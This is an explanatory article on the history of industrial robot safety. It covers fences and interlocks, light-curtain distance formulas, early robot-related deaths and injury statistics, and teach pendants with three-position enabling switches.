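# How robot safety developed: from fences, to human supervision, to software that limits what a robot may do

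## What makes a robot dangerous, and three ways to protect people from it

Robot safety is the part of engineering that aims to keep robots from injuring people nearby. It started in factories, where engineers put fences around heavy robot arms. It now also covers the people who program and watch robots, and the software that controls how robots move.

The usual definition of an industrial robot, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) glossary *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes, used for automation in industry. A manipulator is a chain of segments, usually an arm, that turn or slide against one another, and an axis is one of the directions in which it can turn or slide. "Reprogrammable" is the important word for safety because the same arm can weld car doors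 this year and stack boxes the next, and nobody can tell which by looking at it.

ISO defines a robot as the arm, its controller (the computer and power electronics that drive it) and the means of programming it. This leaves out the tool on the end, called the end-effector, which can completely change how dangerous the robot is. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes this point in its manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, which says that even a harmless-looking arm that lifts only 3 kg can do very dangerous work. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, after factories installed more than 600,000 that year.

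The first robot on an assembly line was a Unimate, which General Motors put to work at its Ternstedt division plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961. George Devol and Joseph Engelberger designed it, and their company, Unimation, built it. The machine is now in The Henry Ford's collection, and the museum's catalogue entry, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*, lists its job as unloading a die-casting press, which forces molten metal into a mould. *Happy 'Big 5-0' Robot!* (Weber, 2011) describes how the arm dropped red-hot door handles, gearshift knobs and other car hardware into pools of cooling liquid, and the line carried the parts to people who trimmed and buffed them by hand. The robot looked like a tank's gun turret on top of a box, and a magnetic drum inside the box held the program. It cost $25,000, took about an hour to program, and ran nearly around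 the clock for more than ten years.

(The sources disagree on some details. The museum lists a weight of 3,000 pounds and Weber gives 4,000. Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Hazards*, date the first installation to 1962, but the museum owns the machine and its date is the safer one.)

The Unimate, the first industrial robot, made the plant safer in one way by taking over a job that could burn people. But it also introduced a new hazard, because it was a ton or more of moving machinery that behaved unlike anything else on the floor.

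### Why a robot is harder to guard than a press

Factories had many dangerous machines long before 1961. But a press closes on the same spot at every stroke, and a lathe spins its workpiece around a fixed axis. A newcomer can see where the danger is, and a guard there removes most of it.

A robot's danger moves with its arm, which OSHA says makes fast or powerful movements through a large volume of space well beyond the robot's base. The Unimate had a seven-foot reach, according to Inventors Digest's *Time tested robot brothers*. Even a half-circle of that radius covers about 7 m² of floor, nearly four times the machine's footprint in the museum's catalogue. When the arm is folded, most of that floor looks free to walk through.

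People also can't predict a robot arm's next move by looking at it. As long as the parts and surroundings stay the same, the motion repeats and a worker can learn it. But OSHA points out that programs are often complex and include rare movements, and that one program can call up another with different speeds and positions. A worker who has watched the same cycle a thousand times may not know what the arm does when a part arrives crooked. This is probably why OSHA names over-familiarity as the most common problem among human errors, ahead of pressing the wrong button. Even the person at the controls can misjudge the arm. If the robot hangs overhead, for example, a command to go left may send it to that person's right.

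A robot can also injure someone by starting when nobody meant it to. A motionless robot may have no power, or it may be waiting for a signal. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker wiped the dirty reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor began working again and sent the signal the program was waiting for, and the arm resumed its path and struck the worker. In another case, someone bumped a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. OSHA's first robot guidance, *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), called for controls that keep a robot from restarting by itself when power returns after a failure. The current international standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), still covers unexpected start-up.

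### Envelope, safeguard and stopping distance

The **working envelope** is all the space that any part of a robot can reach, including its back end and whatever it carries. An arm that pivots on a column may swing its back end while people are watching the gripper, where the work happens. OSHA's 1987 list of accidents includes an operator whom a robot pinned between its back end and a pole. In normal running, a robot uses only part of its envelope. Engineers can limit how far the robot can reach with devices such as mechanical stops on the joints.

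A **safeguard** is a guard or device that keeps people from a hazard, or stops the machine when they come near it. Examples include a fence and a light curtain, which is a row of light beams that stops the robot when a person breaks one of them. Sirens and flashing lights do not count as safeguards, since they protect only people who notice them, understand them and move away. In 1987, OSHA refused to accept warning signals as safeguards and allowed them only as a supplement.

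The **stopping distance** is how far a robot travels after something triggers a stop. It is the distance the arm moves at full speed before the controller reacts, plus the distance it moves while the brakes overcome its momentum. OSHA warned that a robot without power may drop its arm or fling its workpiece, and recommended active braking instead of cutting the power.

An imaginary robot with round numbers will serve as the example here and for the later protections. Its arm moves at 1.5 m/s. Its controller takes 0.1 s to react, and its brakes then slow the arm at 5 m/s². A person nearby walks at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace.

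- Delay: 1.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.15 m.
- Braking: the arm needs 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3 s to come to rest, and in that time covers 1.5² ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.225 m.
- Total: 0.4 s and 0.375 m.

So the arm travels a little over a third of a metre after the stop signal, and a walking person covers 0.64 m in the same 0.4 s. Suppose a light beam stands half a metre from the arm's path. A person who breaks the beam reaches the path about 0.31 s later, when the arm is still moving at roughly 0.44 m/s. The arm can hit them even though the sensor, the controller and the brakes have all worked as designed, because the beam is too close to the path.

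A robot's stopping distance grows faster than its speed. At 3 m/s the delay distance doubles to 0.3 m, but the braking distance quadruples to 0.9 m, because it grows with the square of the speed. The example assumes steady braking, whereas a real arm's stopping distance depends on its load and how far it is extended. Brakes also wear, and OSHA tells employers to recheck a robot's stopping performance and safety distances after installation.

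### Keep people out, have someone watch, or limit the robot

The oldest way to protect people is to keep them out of the working envelope while the robot runs. A fence surrounds the robot, and an interlock (a switch on the gate) stops the robot when the gate opens and prevents a restart until someone has closed the gate again. The fence works whatever the program does, because nobody within it means nobody has to predict the arm's next move. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, who work for a robot-security company, describe physical separation as the main approach in early industrial practice, though they also report that no fence protected the first worker killed by a robot, in 1979. A fence does little for anyone who has to go inside while the power is on. OSHA noted in 1987 that robots had created a new kind of employee, the corrective maintenance worker, who adjusts speeds, corrects grips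 and frees jams, and must sometimes be near the robot to do it.

Human supervision makes safety depend on a person who watches the robot and can stop, correct or approve what it does. That person may stand beside the arm with a teach pendant, the hand-held control for programming and moving it, or may watch a screen from far away. ISO defines an operator in similar terms, as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation. A supervisor can notice things that no one thought to build a sensor for, such as a loose part or a colleague leaning in. But people react more slowly than machines. If the supervisor of the example robot takes half a second to see a problem and press the button, the arm travels 0.75 m before it starts to brake, and another 0.375 m before it stops. One remedy is to slow the robot down while a person is close. OSHA gives a limit of 250 mm per second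 for programming by hand, and at that speed the example robot moves no more than about 3 cm after the stop signal.

In the third arrangement, software limits what the robot may do. Simple versions cap speed and restrict position, stopping an arm that moves too fast or leaves its permitted space. More elaborate versions, called safety filters, check each command before it reaches the motors and change or replace any that would lead to harm. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that run on learned AI models, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for such checks during operation. They reason that screening an instruction's wording is not enough, because a harmlessly worded instruction can still lead to a dangerous movement. Software reacts far faster than a supervisor and, unlike a fence, can let people and robots share a room. But it needs accurate information about its surroundings.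 A filter that relies on a laser scanner will pass a dangerous command if the scanner misses a person. OSHA also cautions that a failed component can cause an unexpected movement even in a robot with speed and position limits.

### A history in three stages

Feng and colleagues also divide the history of robot safety into three stages, but slightly differently. Their first stage is functional safety, which belongs to the classic industrial robot and addresses faults. If a sensor fails or a control program contains a mistake, the arm may do something its designers never intended. Engineers respond with systematic hazard analysis, duplicate components, and Safety Integrity Levels, which grade how dependable each protective function has to be.

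Physical safety came with collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. These robots can hurt someone even when they work correctly, because contact is part of the job. The standards of this stage therefore limit how hard a robot may press or strike, using tables of limits on force, pressure and energy based on what a human body can bear.

Behavioral safety is the most recent stage and, according to the survey, the least codified. It concerns harm from the choices a robot's control system makes in surroundings it can only partly observe, when every component is working and no unusual force is involved. Self-driving cars first made this problem urgent, and robots controlled by large AI models have made it more so. One example would be a robot that follows a malicious instruction.

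These stages do not correspond exactly to the three arrangements. Feng and colleagues sort by what goes wrong, whereas fences, supervisors and software differ in how they protect people. A fence, for example, protects against both a broken sensor and a bad decision. Human supervision has no stage of its own in the survey, and software limits appear in at least two, as force control in collaborative robots and as monitoring during operation in AI-driven ones. The survey also places the whole shift within the past three decades, although factories had already been using robots for more than thirty years when that period began. It links the later stages more to new kinds of machine than to the failure of earlier protections, which matters for explaining why the layers arose.

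The survey's most useful point is that the stages are "cumulative rather than substitutive". A robot that runs on a large AI model still needs an interlock and must still touch people gently. Older documents support this and suggest that the stages overlapped earlier than a strict sequence would imply. In its 1987 guidelines, OSHA recommended interlocked fences, an emergency stop on the programmer's portable control, and an automatic stop for any robot that moved at an abnormal speed or left its operating envelope.

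## Fences, gates and light curtains, and the deaths that showed their limits

A robot cell consists of a robot, the machines it serves and the barrier around them. If the barrier is a fence, it needs a gate, and the gate needs a switch that stops the robot before anyone can reach it and keeps it stopped.

### How a robot cell keeps people out

A fixed fence is a barrier that nobody can take down without tools. Under OSHA's 1987 guidelines, it should also keep people from getting through, over, under or around it, and leave anyone working just inside it enough room to stay clear of the arm and anything in its gripper. In *Working with robots*, Etherton and Collins (1990) recommend a height of at least six feet (1.8 m). Both worked for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research agency, which investigated the 1984 and 1986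 deaths described below.

People sometimes have to go inside the fence to clear a jam or pick up a dropped part, so it has a gate with an interlock. Under the 1986 US robot standard, which Etherton and Collins quote, opening the gate had to either stop the robot and cut the power to its motors, or stop automatic operation of the robot and any other equipment that might hurt someone. The other equipment matters because a robot usually works beside a press or conveyor, which can also crush a person. Some gates also stay locked until the machinery stops.

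A gate is a nuisance where someone loads parts by hand every minute, so a light curtain or a weight-sensing floor mat can replace it there. A light curtain detects people only while they are in its beams, so it misses anyone who has walked through and is standing beside the robot. A mat detects people for as long as they stand on it. OSHA expected such devices to be fail-safe, meaning a fault inside the device either makes no difference or leaves the robot in a safe state.

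All these devices are wired into the stop circuit. In a common design, a current runs in a loop through the gate switch, the light curtain and every emergency-stop button, and the robot can move only while the current flows. Opening the gate or cutting a cable breaks the loop, so damage tends to stop the robot instead of leaving people unprotected.

Safeguards have to control how a robot restarts as well as how it stops. The 1986 standard required a person to operate a restart control after the gate closed. Otherwise, a gate that swung shut behind a maintenance worker could restart the robot with the worker still inside. OSHA wanted the control outside the barrier. The international standard on where to put safeguards, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), goes further by requiring extra measures against an unexpected restart wherever a whole person fits inside the protected space. If no sensor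 covers that space, designers have to make sure that nobody in it can reach the restart button.

Automatic restarts are a danger with mobile machines as well as caged robot arms. In 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues report in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* that the forklift's sensors had detected an obstruction and stopped it. Investigators believe the coordinator then bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic. He had not pressed the emergency stop, which the manufacturer required before anyone cleared an obstruction. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically and the forks came down on him.

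An open gate is not enough protection for someone repairing a robot. In a lockout, the repairer turns off the power, puts a padlock on the switch and keeps the key, so that no colleague can turn the robot back on by mistake. In its 1987 guidelines, OSHA asked for each robot to have its own circuit breaker, which could be locked only in the "off" position. OSHA also told employers to deal with stored energy, because a spring or a tank of compressed air can still move an arm after the electricity is off. In one of its examples, a robot went into an emergency stop that delayed the release of its compressed air. When the robot came out of the stop, its arm jumped and jammed the operator's thumb. OSHA's current manual applies the federal lockout rule to robot maintenance, and it lists a missing or faulty lockout as a possible cause of the accident in which someone bumped the power switch during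 a colleague's repair.

### How far from the robot a light curtain must stand

A light curtain only triggers a stop, so it has to stand far enough away that the robot comes to rest before a walking person arrives. Engineers have long used this rule:

S = K × T + C

- S is the smallest allowed distance between the light curtain and the danger.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches, normally 1.6 m/s for walking.
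- T is the total stopping time, from the moment the person breaks the beam until the danger is over.
- C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the curtain before the curtain reacts. Wider gaps between the beams need a bigger allowance.

For the example robot, T is 0.4 s. A person walks 0.64 m in that time (K × T), so S is 0.64 m plus C. If a hand could get 0.1 m past the beams undetected, the light curtain would have to stand at least 0.74 m from the arm's path. The beam in the earlier example was only 0.5 m from the path, which is 0.14 m too close even for someone who doesn't reach forward.

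The current standard has changed one symbol and added another. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. The "reaching distance", D_DS, replaces the old C. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, designers now set it by considering how a person might reach over, through or under the beams. Z is a further margin for factors such as measurement errors, stray reflections and brakes that weaken with age. The example robot still needs the same 0.64 m, now with D_DS and Z added.

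(There is a wrinkle in the choice of K. For a moving hand or arm, Pilz gives 2 m/s, which would make the first term 0.8 m. But when the result comes out above half a metre, the designer may go back to walking speed, as long as the final distance is at least half a metre.)

T includes the robot's stopping time, the delay in the safety electronics and a tolerance. Engineers who measure it use the longest of ten stops. Each extra tenth of a second adds 16 cm to the required distance. If the brakes wear and the robot takes 0.6 s to stop instead of 0.4 s, a curtain that was originally in the right place is now 32 cm too close.

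ISO's rule covers people who walk or reach, but not those who run, jump or fall. ISO defends its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m before the example robot stopped. The simple formula also assumes that the danger stays in a fixed zone. The 2024 edition has an extra term for machinery that moves towards the person, which matters once robots leave their cells.

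### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

In January 1979, an automated storage system killed Robert Williams, a worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The system was five storeys high and used one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms to fetch castings from the shelves. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Williams had gone up to the third level to investigate a malfunction when one of the vehicles struck him from behind and crushed him. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was fetching a part himself when the robot's arm hit him in the head. The court gives the date as 26 January and the museum as the 25th.

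Williams's family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury found its manufacturer, Litton, liable for negligence and breach of warranty and awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting fault, and then tried to recover the money from Ford. It said Ford had promised to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim under the law on who may claim such a payment. Neither that court nor the lower appeal court decided whether Ford had broken its promise.

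That unanswered question matters more for safety than the missing fence. Williams had gone in because the system wasn't working properly, so he would have needed to get past a fence even if there had been one. If Litton's account is right, there was a way to hold the vehicles still while he was among them, but nobody had used it.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He was checking a faulty robot. Opening the robot's barrier would have cut the power, but he jumped over it and apparently started the robot by accident. The robot pinned him against the machine next to it. His colleagues couldn't stop the robot because they didn't know how it worked.

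*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes four Japanese victims without naming them. The first, probably Urada, was a repairman who climbed a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. The second climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. The third switched the robot back on before he was completely out of its way. The fourth was still within reach of a welding robot when a colleague started it without realising he was there. A padlock on the power switch would have saved the fourth man, but a restart button outside the fence might not have, because the colleague who pressed it might not have seen him.

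After Urada's death, the International Labour Organization blamed human error for most robot accidents and said workers could avoid them by being more aware of the risks, according to *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. The organization also asked designers to build in protection. Kawasaki's plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two, which suggests that the barrier Urada jumped had been too low.

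### The die-cast operator in Michigan

The best-documented early death is that of a 34-year-old die-cast operator in Michigan in July 1984. Sanderson and colleagues from NIOSH visited the plant a month later and interviewed the managers, operators and rescuers.

The company had about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, two of them served by robots. The robot in this case was a hydraulic Unimate, according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, so it came from the same family as the machine at Trenton 23 years before. It took a hot casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a tank to cool and put it in a press that trimmed off the excess metal. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute. The company had bought the robot second-hand and fitted it into an existing production cell. Etherton and Collins add that the company designed the layout and safeguards itself, without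 help from the robot's manufacturer.

Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate guarded two sides of the robot. The upper rail was at waist height. But the barrier left a 32-inch (81 cm) opening between the gate and the die-casting machine, wide enough for an adult to walk through without turning sideways, and a 19-inch (48 cm) gap at the other end, between the rail and the trimming press. The company had also set a four-inch-thick steel post, which it called the "safety pole", in the floor near the robot to keep the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed.

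At about one o'clock on Saturday 21 July, the operator went inside the rails while the robot was running. He either climbed over or through the rails or walked through one of the gaps. He didn't use the gate, whose interlock would have stopped the robot. He had an air hose with him, and several colleagues thought he wanted to blow scrap metal off the floor. The robot's back end turned and pinned him against the safety pole.

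The robot stalled against his chest but kept pushing, because its program had not finished the movement. The operator of the next machine couldn't see him. After hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes, that operator went to look and found him slumped but upright. Co-workers tried and failed to move the robot with its teach pendant. Someone brought a second pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free him. Etherton and Collins estimated that he had been trapped for about half an hour. He died in hospital five days later. X-rays showed no broken bones, and the medical examiner found no sign of crushing. The pressure had stopped his heart and breathing, and his brain had gone too long without oxygen.

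Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the man's own behaviour may have been the main cause, and there is some evidence for this. He had fifteen years' experience in die-casting, and three weeks earlier he had finished a one-week course that taught him not to go near the robot while it was running. Coworkers had seen him do it before and warned him. The US Centers for Disease Control report *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* says that someone else usually cleaned the floor, with the robot on hold. The man had nicknamed the robot "Robby", and the researchers wondered whether workers who think of a robot as a teammate pay less attention to the danger.

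But the layout made his mistake easy to make and likely to be fatal. Using the gate would have stopped production, but he could walk through the gap without stopping it. Nobody at the plant seems to have noticed that a person could be trapped between the pole and the back of the robot. CDC points out that people often assume they are safe behind a robot, where the arm is not working. OSHA's current manual describes the same accident and lists two possible causes: perimeter guarding that let a worker in without stopping the robot, and a badly placed pole. It doesn't list the operator's behaviour. Focusing on the layout is more useful than focusing on his behaviour, because an employer can quickly close a gap in a fence, while warnings and a training course had already failed to keep this man out.

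The company put up a six-foot chain-link fence, closed the gaps and removed the pole. In December 1984 NIOSH issued a nationwide alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, which recommended that employers install barriers with interlocked gates. As a backup, NIOSH recommended light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors that would stop the robot if someone got past the barrier without using the gate. Such a sensor in the 32-inch opening would have stopped the robot if that was where the operator entered. NIOSH also recommended barriers around any post that could trap a person, and floor markings to show how far the robot could move.

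Even a complete fence does not address the half hour of pressure. Sanderson and colleagues proposed software that would reverse the robot when it met an obstruction, and mentioned one American manufacturer that had already developed such a system. So people were thinking about software that limits a robot's movements while many factories were still putting up their first proper fences.

### Which American death came first

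Sanderson and colleagues call the 1984 case "the first publicly documented robot-related fatality in the United States", although Williams had died five years earlier. They don't mention Williams, so any explanation for the omission is partly guesswork.

One likely reason the Michigan death was called the first is that NIOSH was still setting up its system for tracking robot accidents. It learned of the death because a local official reported it to a voluntary scheme for deaths involving products. CDC qualifies the claim, calling the death the first documented case "based on information available to NIOSH". The definition of a robot may also have played a part. Sanderson and colleagues require a reprogrammable manipulator, so they may not have counted a vehicle that moves castings between shelves, even one with an arm. But "publicly documented" is hard to defend, because newspapers had reported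 the $10 million verdict for a "killing by robot" in August 1983.

NIOSH researchers have since accepted the earlier date. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) starts with the 1979 death and describes the 1984 case as the first robot death NIOSH investigated under its fatality programme.

### A second fence with a hole in it

On 11 October 1986, a robot killed a 51-year-old operator at a car parts factory. Etherton and Collins investigated this case as well. The robot moved heavy starter-motor housings in and out of three milling machines. The cell had a fence with a folding gate, but only half of the gate had an interlock, and the fence had two openings with no gate or sensor. Nobody knows why the man went in while the robot was running. The arm made a normal programmed move, knocked him backwards onto a conveyor and pressed down on his chest.

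He had worked with the system for nine years and had helped install it. Ten months before his death, the same robot had hit him on the head. The company responded by adding the folding gate and telling him again to stop the robot before going in, but it left the openings as they were.

After he died, the company closed them and changed the program so that the robot would lose power if a movement took longer than it should. This is a crude way to detect that something or someone is blocking the arm, but it would have limited how long the robot pressed on either man.

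These two deaths suggest that self-discipline is a weak substitute for a complete fence, though two cases can't settle the question. Both men had plenty of reasons to be careful, and one had already been hurt by the same machine. Sanderson and colleagues report that some European countries were moving towards less guarding at the time, out of concern that fences might give workers a false sense of security and weaken their self-discipline. That concern has some basis, since a partly guarded cell can look safer than it is.

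### What the accident counts can and can't tell

Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish study of 36 robot injuries. Fourteen happened during normal operation and 15 while people were repairing, programming or setting up the robot; the other seven are unaccounted for. Since 1987, OSHA has cited Swedish and Japanese studies as evidence that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation. These Swedish injuries fit that claim, but almost as many happened during normal operation as during repair, programming and setup.

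According to CDC, workers who climbed in without permission accounted for only 11.2% of the injuries in a Japanese survey and 5.1% in a Swedish one. Both percentages are based on very few cases. For Japan, CDC cites the same 1977 paper that Sanderson and colleagues use for a group of 18 accidents, and if the percentage refers to that group, it represents two people. Still, the figures help correct the impression left by the early deaths, in which the victims had usually gone past a safeguard. Many injured workers had probably gone inside because their job required it.

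American death records show a similar pattern. Layne searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, the robot hit or trapped the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance. Seventeen of those specify the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of those 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. People may do these small, frequent jobs without locking off the power because they expect to be out again in a minute.

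Layne's method probably misses some deaths, because it can't find one if the description doesn't include any of the search words. A description may also omit that someone was doing maintenance. Descriptions mentioned maintenance in 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of 22 in the second. Part of that rise may be due to better records, because the space for descriptions grew considerably in 2011.

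Newer counts include people who survived:

- *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Robots fixed in place caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mainly broke legs and feet.
- Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in one state. About 85% were for medical care only, with no more than a week off work. A fifth were for overexertion and similar strains, for example from loading parts, so the robot need not have touched the person at all.

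The Ohio study suggests that the deaths are a small part of a larger and generally milder problem. It also found that yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. But it covers only employers insured by the state, so it leaves out some large companies that insure themselves. Suresh and colleagues class about three quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but they worked from descriptions of one to three sentences, and their examples of collaborative work include ordinary jobs such as welding and material handling. The figure therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the injured worked with robots designed to share space with people.

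None of these counts gives the risk per robot or per hour. Calculating that would mean dividing the injuries by the number of robots in use or, better, by the hours people spent within reach of them, but the studies don't have those hours. Sanderson and colleagues quote the closest figure, one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977, but it covers only that country and year and doesn't account for hours.

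American robot deaths stayed roughly level from 1992 to 2017, at seven to nine in most five-year periods, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The average robot may have become much safer, but we can't tell from these figures, because Layne doesn't give the number of robots in American workplaces or the number of people working near them. Maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 deaths, but that doesn't prove that an hour of maintenance is more dangerous than an hour of normal work. It probably is, since most people are on the other side of the fence during normal work.

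### People whose job is inside the fence

A complete fence is very good at protecting people who have no reason to go inside it. It doesn't need to detect them or rely on their training. Accident records don't include the accidents that fences prevented, so the counts above don't show how many passers-by and machine operators fences have saved.

A fence protects maintenance workers much less, because they have to work inside it. They depend on the interlock to stop the robot and on a lockout to keep it stopped. Those are enough for a job like replacing a worn gripper. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for this kind of work, and in most of the maintenance deaths where the task is known, it seems the job could at least have been started with the power off.

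But some jobs need the robot to move. A programmer teaching the arm a new path may have to stand close enough to see whether the gripper meets the part, and a technician may not be able to find an intermittent fault while the robot is switched off. When someone has to work inside the cell with the power on, OSHA's manual tells employers to put the robot in manual mode at reduced speed. It warns that some of the cell's normal safeguards may not be active then, so the people closest to the arm can have fewer automatic protections than someone outside the cell.

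In its 1984 alert, NIOSH recommended instruments that would let people find faults from outside as often as possible. When someone had to go within the robot's reach, it said a second worker should stand by to turn the robot off. Etherton and Collins also suggested posting a colleague at the control panel during short repairs to keep anyone else from starting the robot. They warned that this was also risky, because two people working on the same robot can misunderstand each other.

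## A person at the robot with a stop button

OSHA's list of typical robot accidents includes an arm that moved erratically during programming and struck the operator. When the power is on and no fence separates a programmer from the robot, the programmer's safety depends on how fast they react, so engineers slowed the robot down and gave programmers quicker ways to stop it.

### Teaching a robot by hand

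Some keys on a teach pendant move the arm up, sideways or outwards. When the tool reaches the right spot, the programmer presses another key to store the position, then steers the arm to the next one. In automatic mode, the controller moves the arm through the stored positions at working speed.

Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, describe a factory where robots welded steel frames for computer cabinets. The operator stood 10 to 20 inches (25 to 50 cm) from the welding nozzle to correct the position of a weld. About 30 times a day, an operator also went up to the arm to clean the welding tip and couldn't reach the emergency stop from there. The plant had no safety gates, floor mats or lockout procedure.

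Pendants could also cause mistakes. Two of the plant's robot models came from the same manufacturer and did similar work, but their pendants had very different layouts, and the keys on one gave no tactile feedback when pressed. Helander and Karwan cite a Swedish study of 15 robot accidents in which pressing the wrong control was a common cause.

The main protection against such mistakes is a reduced-speed mode, in which the controller caps the robot's speed while the programmer teaches it. The 1986 US standard set the cap at 25 cm/s, the limit that OSHA still gives. The standard also required the cap to hold for each axis after any single reasonably foreseeable malfunction. Without this rule, a programmer who chose a slow speed would have no protection from a fault that overrode it. The operators at the welding plant taught their robots at only 0.7 cm/s, but they once had a close call when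 the power was disrupted and the arm suddenly moved downwards.

The pendant also carries an emergency stop. In the late 1980s, a draft US standard called for this button to be red, unobstructed and easy to reach, but did not specify its position or size. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) tested ten positions and two sizes on a dummy pendant. Twelve men watched a real robot from behind a plywood barrier, with three fingers on a touch pad. When the arm made an erratic move, they lifted their fingers and hit the stop.

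The hand took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds to reach the stop button. It was fastest when the button was an inch wide and on the front of the pendant, beside the other keys. The timer started only when the fingers left the pad, so these figures exclude most of the delay, which is the time it took to notice the robot's movement and decide to act. The best arrangement was about 0.06 seconds faster than the worst, and a robot moving at 25 cm/s travels 1.5 cm in that time.

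### Why the enabling switch has three positions

An enabling switch lets a person stop the robot without reaching for anything. It is usually on the back of the pendant, under the fingers, and the robot can move only while the programmer holds it. The programmer still uses the direction keys to move the arm. The common early type had two positions, pressed to allow movement and released to stop it. Robot engineers called it a deadman switch because it would stop the machine if the operator died or had an accident.

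In 1998, Fukui, Kamino and colleagues at IDEC, a Japanese switch manufacturer, explained why a button that stops the robot when released was not enough. Their paper, *Development of Three-Position Enabling Switch Pursuing Safety Operation*, describes a test at Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety in which people held down such a button while a robot gave a demonstration. The robot then suddenly rushed towards them, though the researchers had set it up so that it couldn't touch anyone. Everyone knew that releasing the button would stop the robot, but one or two of the twenty-odd people stiffened and kept pressing.

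A three-position switch stops the robot if a frightened person clenches their hand. A light squeeze turns the switch on, and a hard squeeze turns it off again. Epson's *Enable Switch*, a page from a robot manual, labels this third position "panic". After a hard squeeze, the contacts stay open until the hand fully releases the switch, so that the robot doesn't start moving again as the person loosens their grip. According to *Operation of enabling switches*, a product guide, the switch also needs two separate circuits, so that the robot still stops if the contacts in one of them weld together.

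The evidence that people clench the switch is slim. Fukui and colleagues heard about the Japanese test privately from Sugimoto, a researcher at the institute, and only one or two people in it couldn't let go. A note in the 1999 US robot standard mentions tests in which people either released an object or held on tighter, but gives no numbers. IDEC also had a commercial interest because it sold switches. Still, a third position is a small addition to a switch, and with only two positions a clenched hand would keep the robot moving. A faster arm may make a bad reaction more likely. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked with a robot in virtual reality and reported more surprise and fear as its arm sped up, though the experiment didn't test whether they could let go of a switch.

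Standards bodies quickly adopted the three-position switch. An ISO standard for automated manufacturing systems specified it in 1994. Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues report in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics* that the US robot standard made it compulsory for new robots from June 2001. The international robot standard included the same requirement in 2006, according to Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues in *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety*.

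The switch also has to be comfortable, because a programmer may hold it all day. In the models that Miyauchi and colleagues describe, the middle position takes about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams, and pushing through to the third takes 15 to 25 newtons. A middle position that is too stiff tires people with a weak grip, while people with a strong grip keep stopping the robot by accident if the third is too easy to reach. Kamatani and colleagues cite Japanese figures in which men's grip is on average about 17 kg stronger than women's. To suit these differences, IDEC made its hand-held version in several strengths and sizes.

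On a current Universal Robots pendant, releasing the enabling button in manual mode stops the arm but leaves it powered, with its brakes released, according to the manufacturer's *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions*. In automatic mode, the robot moves whether or not anyone is holding the button.

### A second person inside the fence

An enabling switch protects the person holding it, but a colleague who leans in to look at the gripper depends on the programmer holding the switch to notice if something goes wrong.

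The standby worker whom NIOSH recommended has to see and recognise the danger, then reach a button, all from further away. In *Development of 3-Position Enabling Switches Compliant with International Safety Standards*, Nobuhiro, Fukui and colleagues describe a different arrangement in the 1999 US standard. Normally only the programmer may be in the robot's space during teaching. Anyone else who has to go in must also carry an enabling switch, often a hand grip with no other controls. Only the programmer directs the robot, but anyone inside can stop it by letting go of their switch or clenching it.

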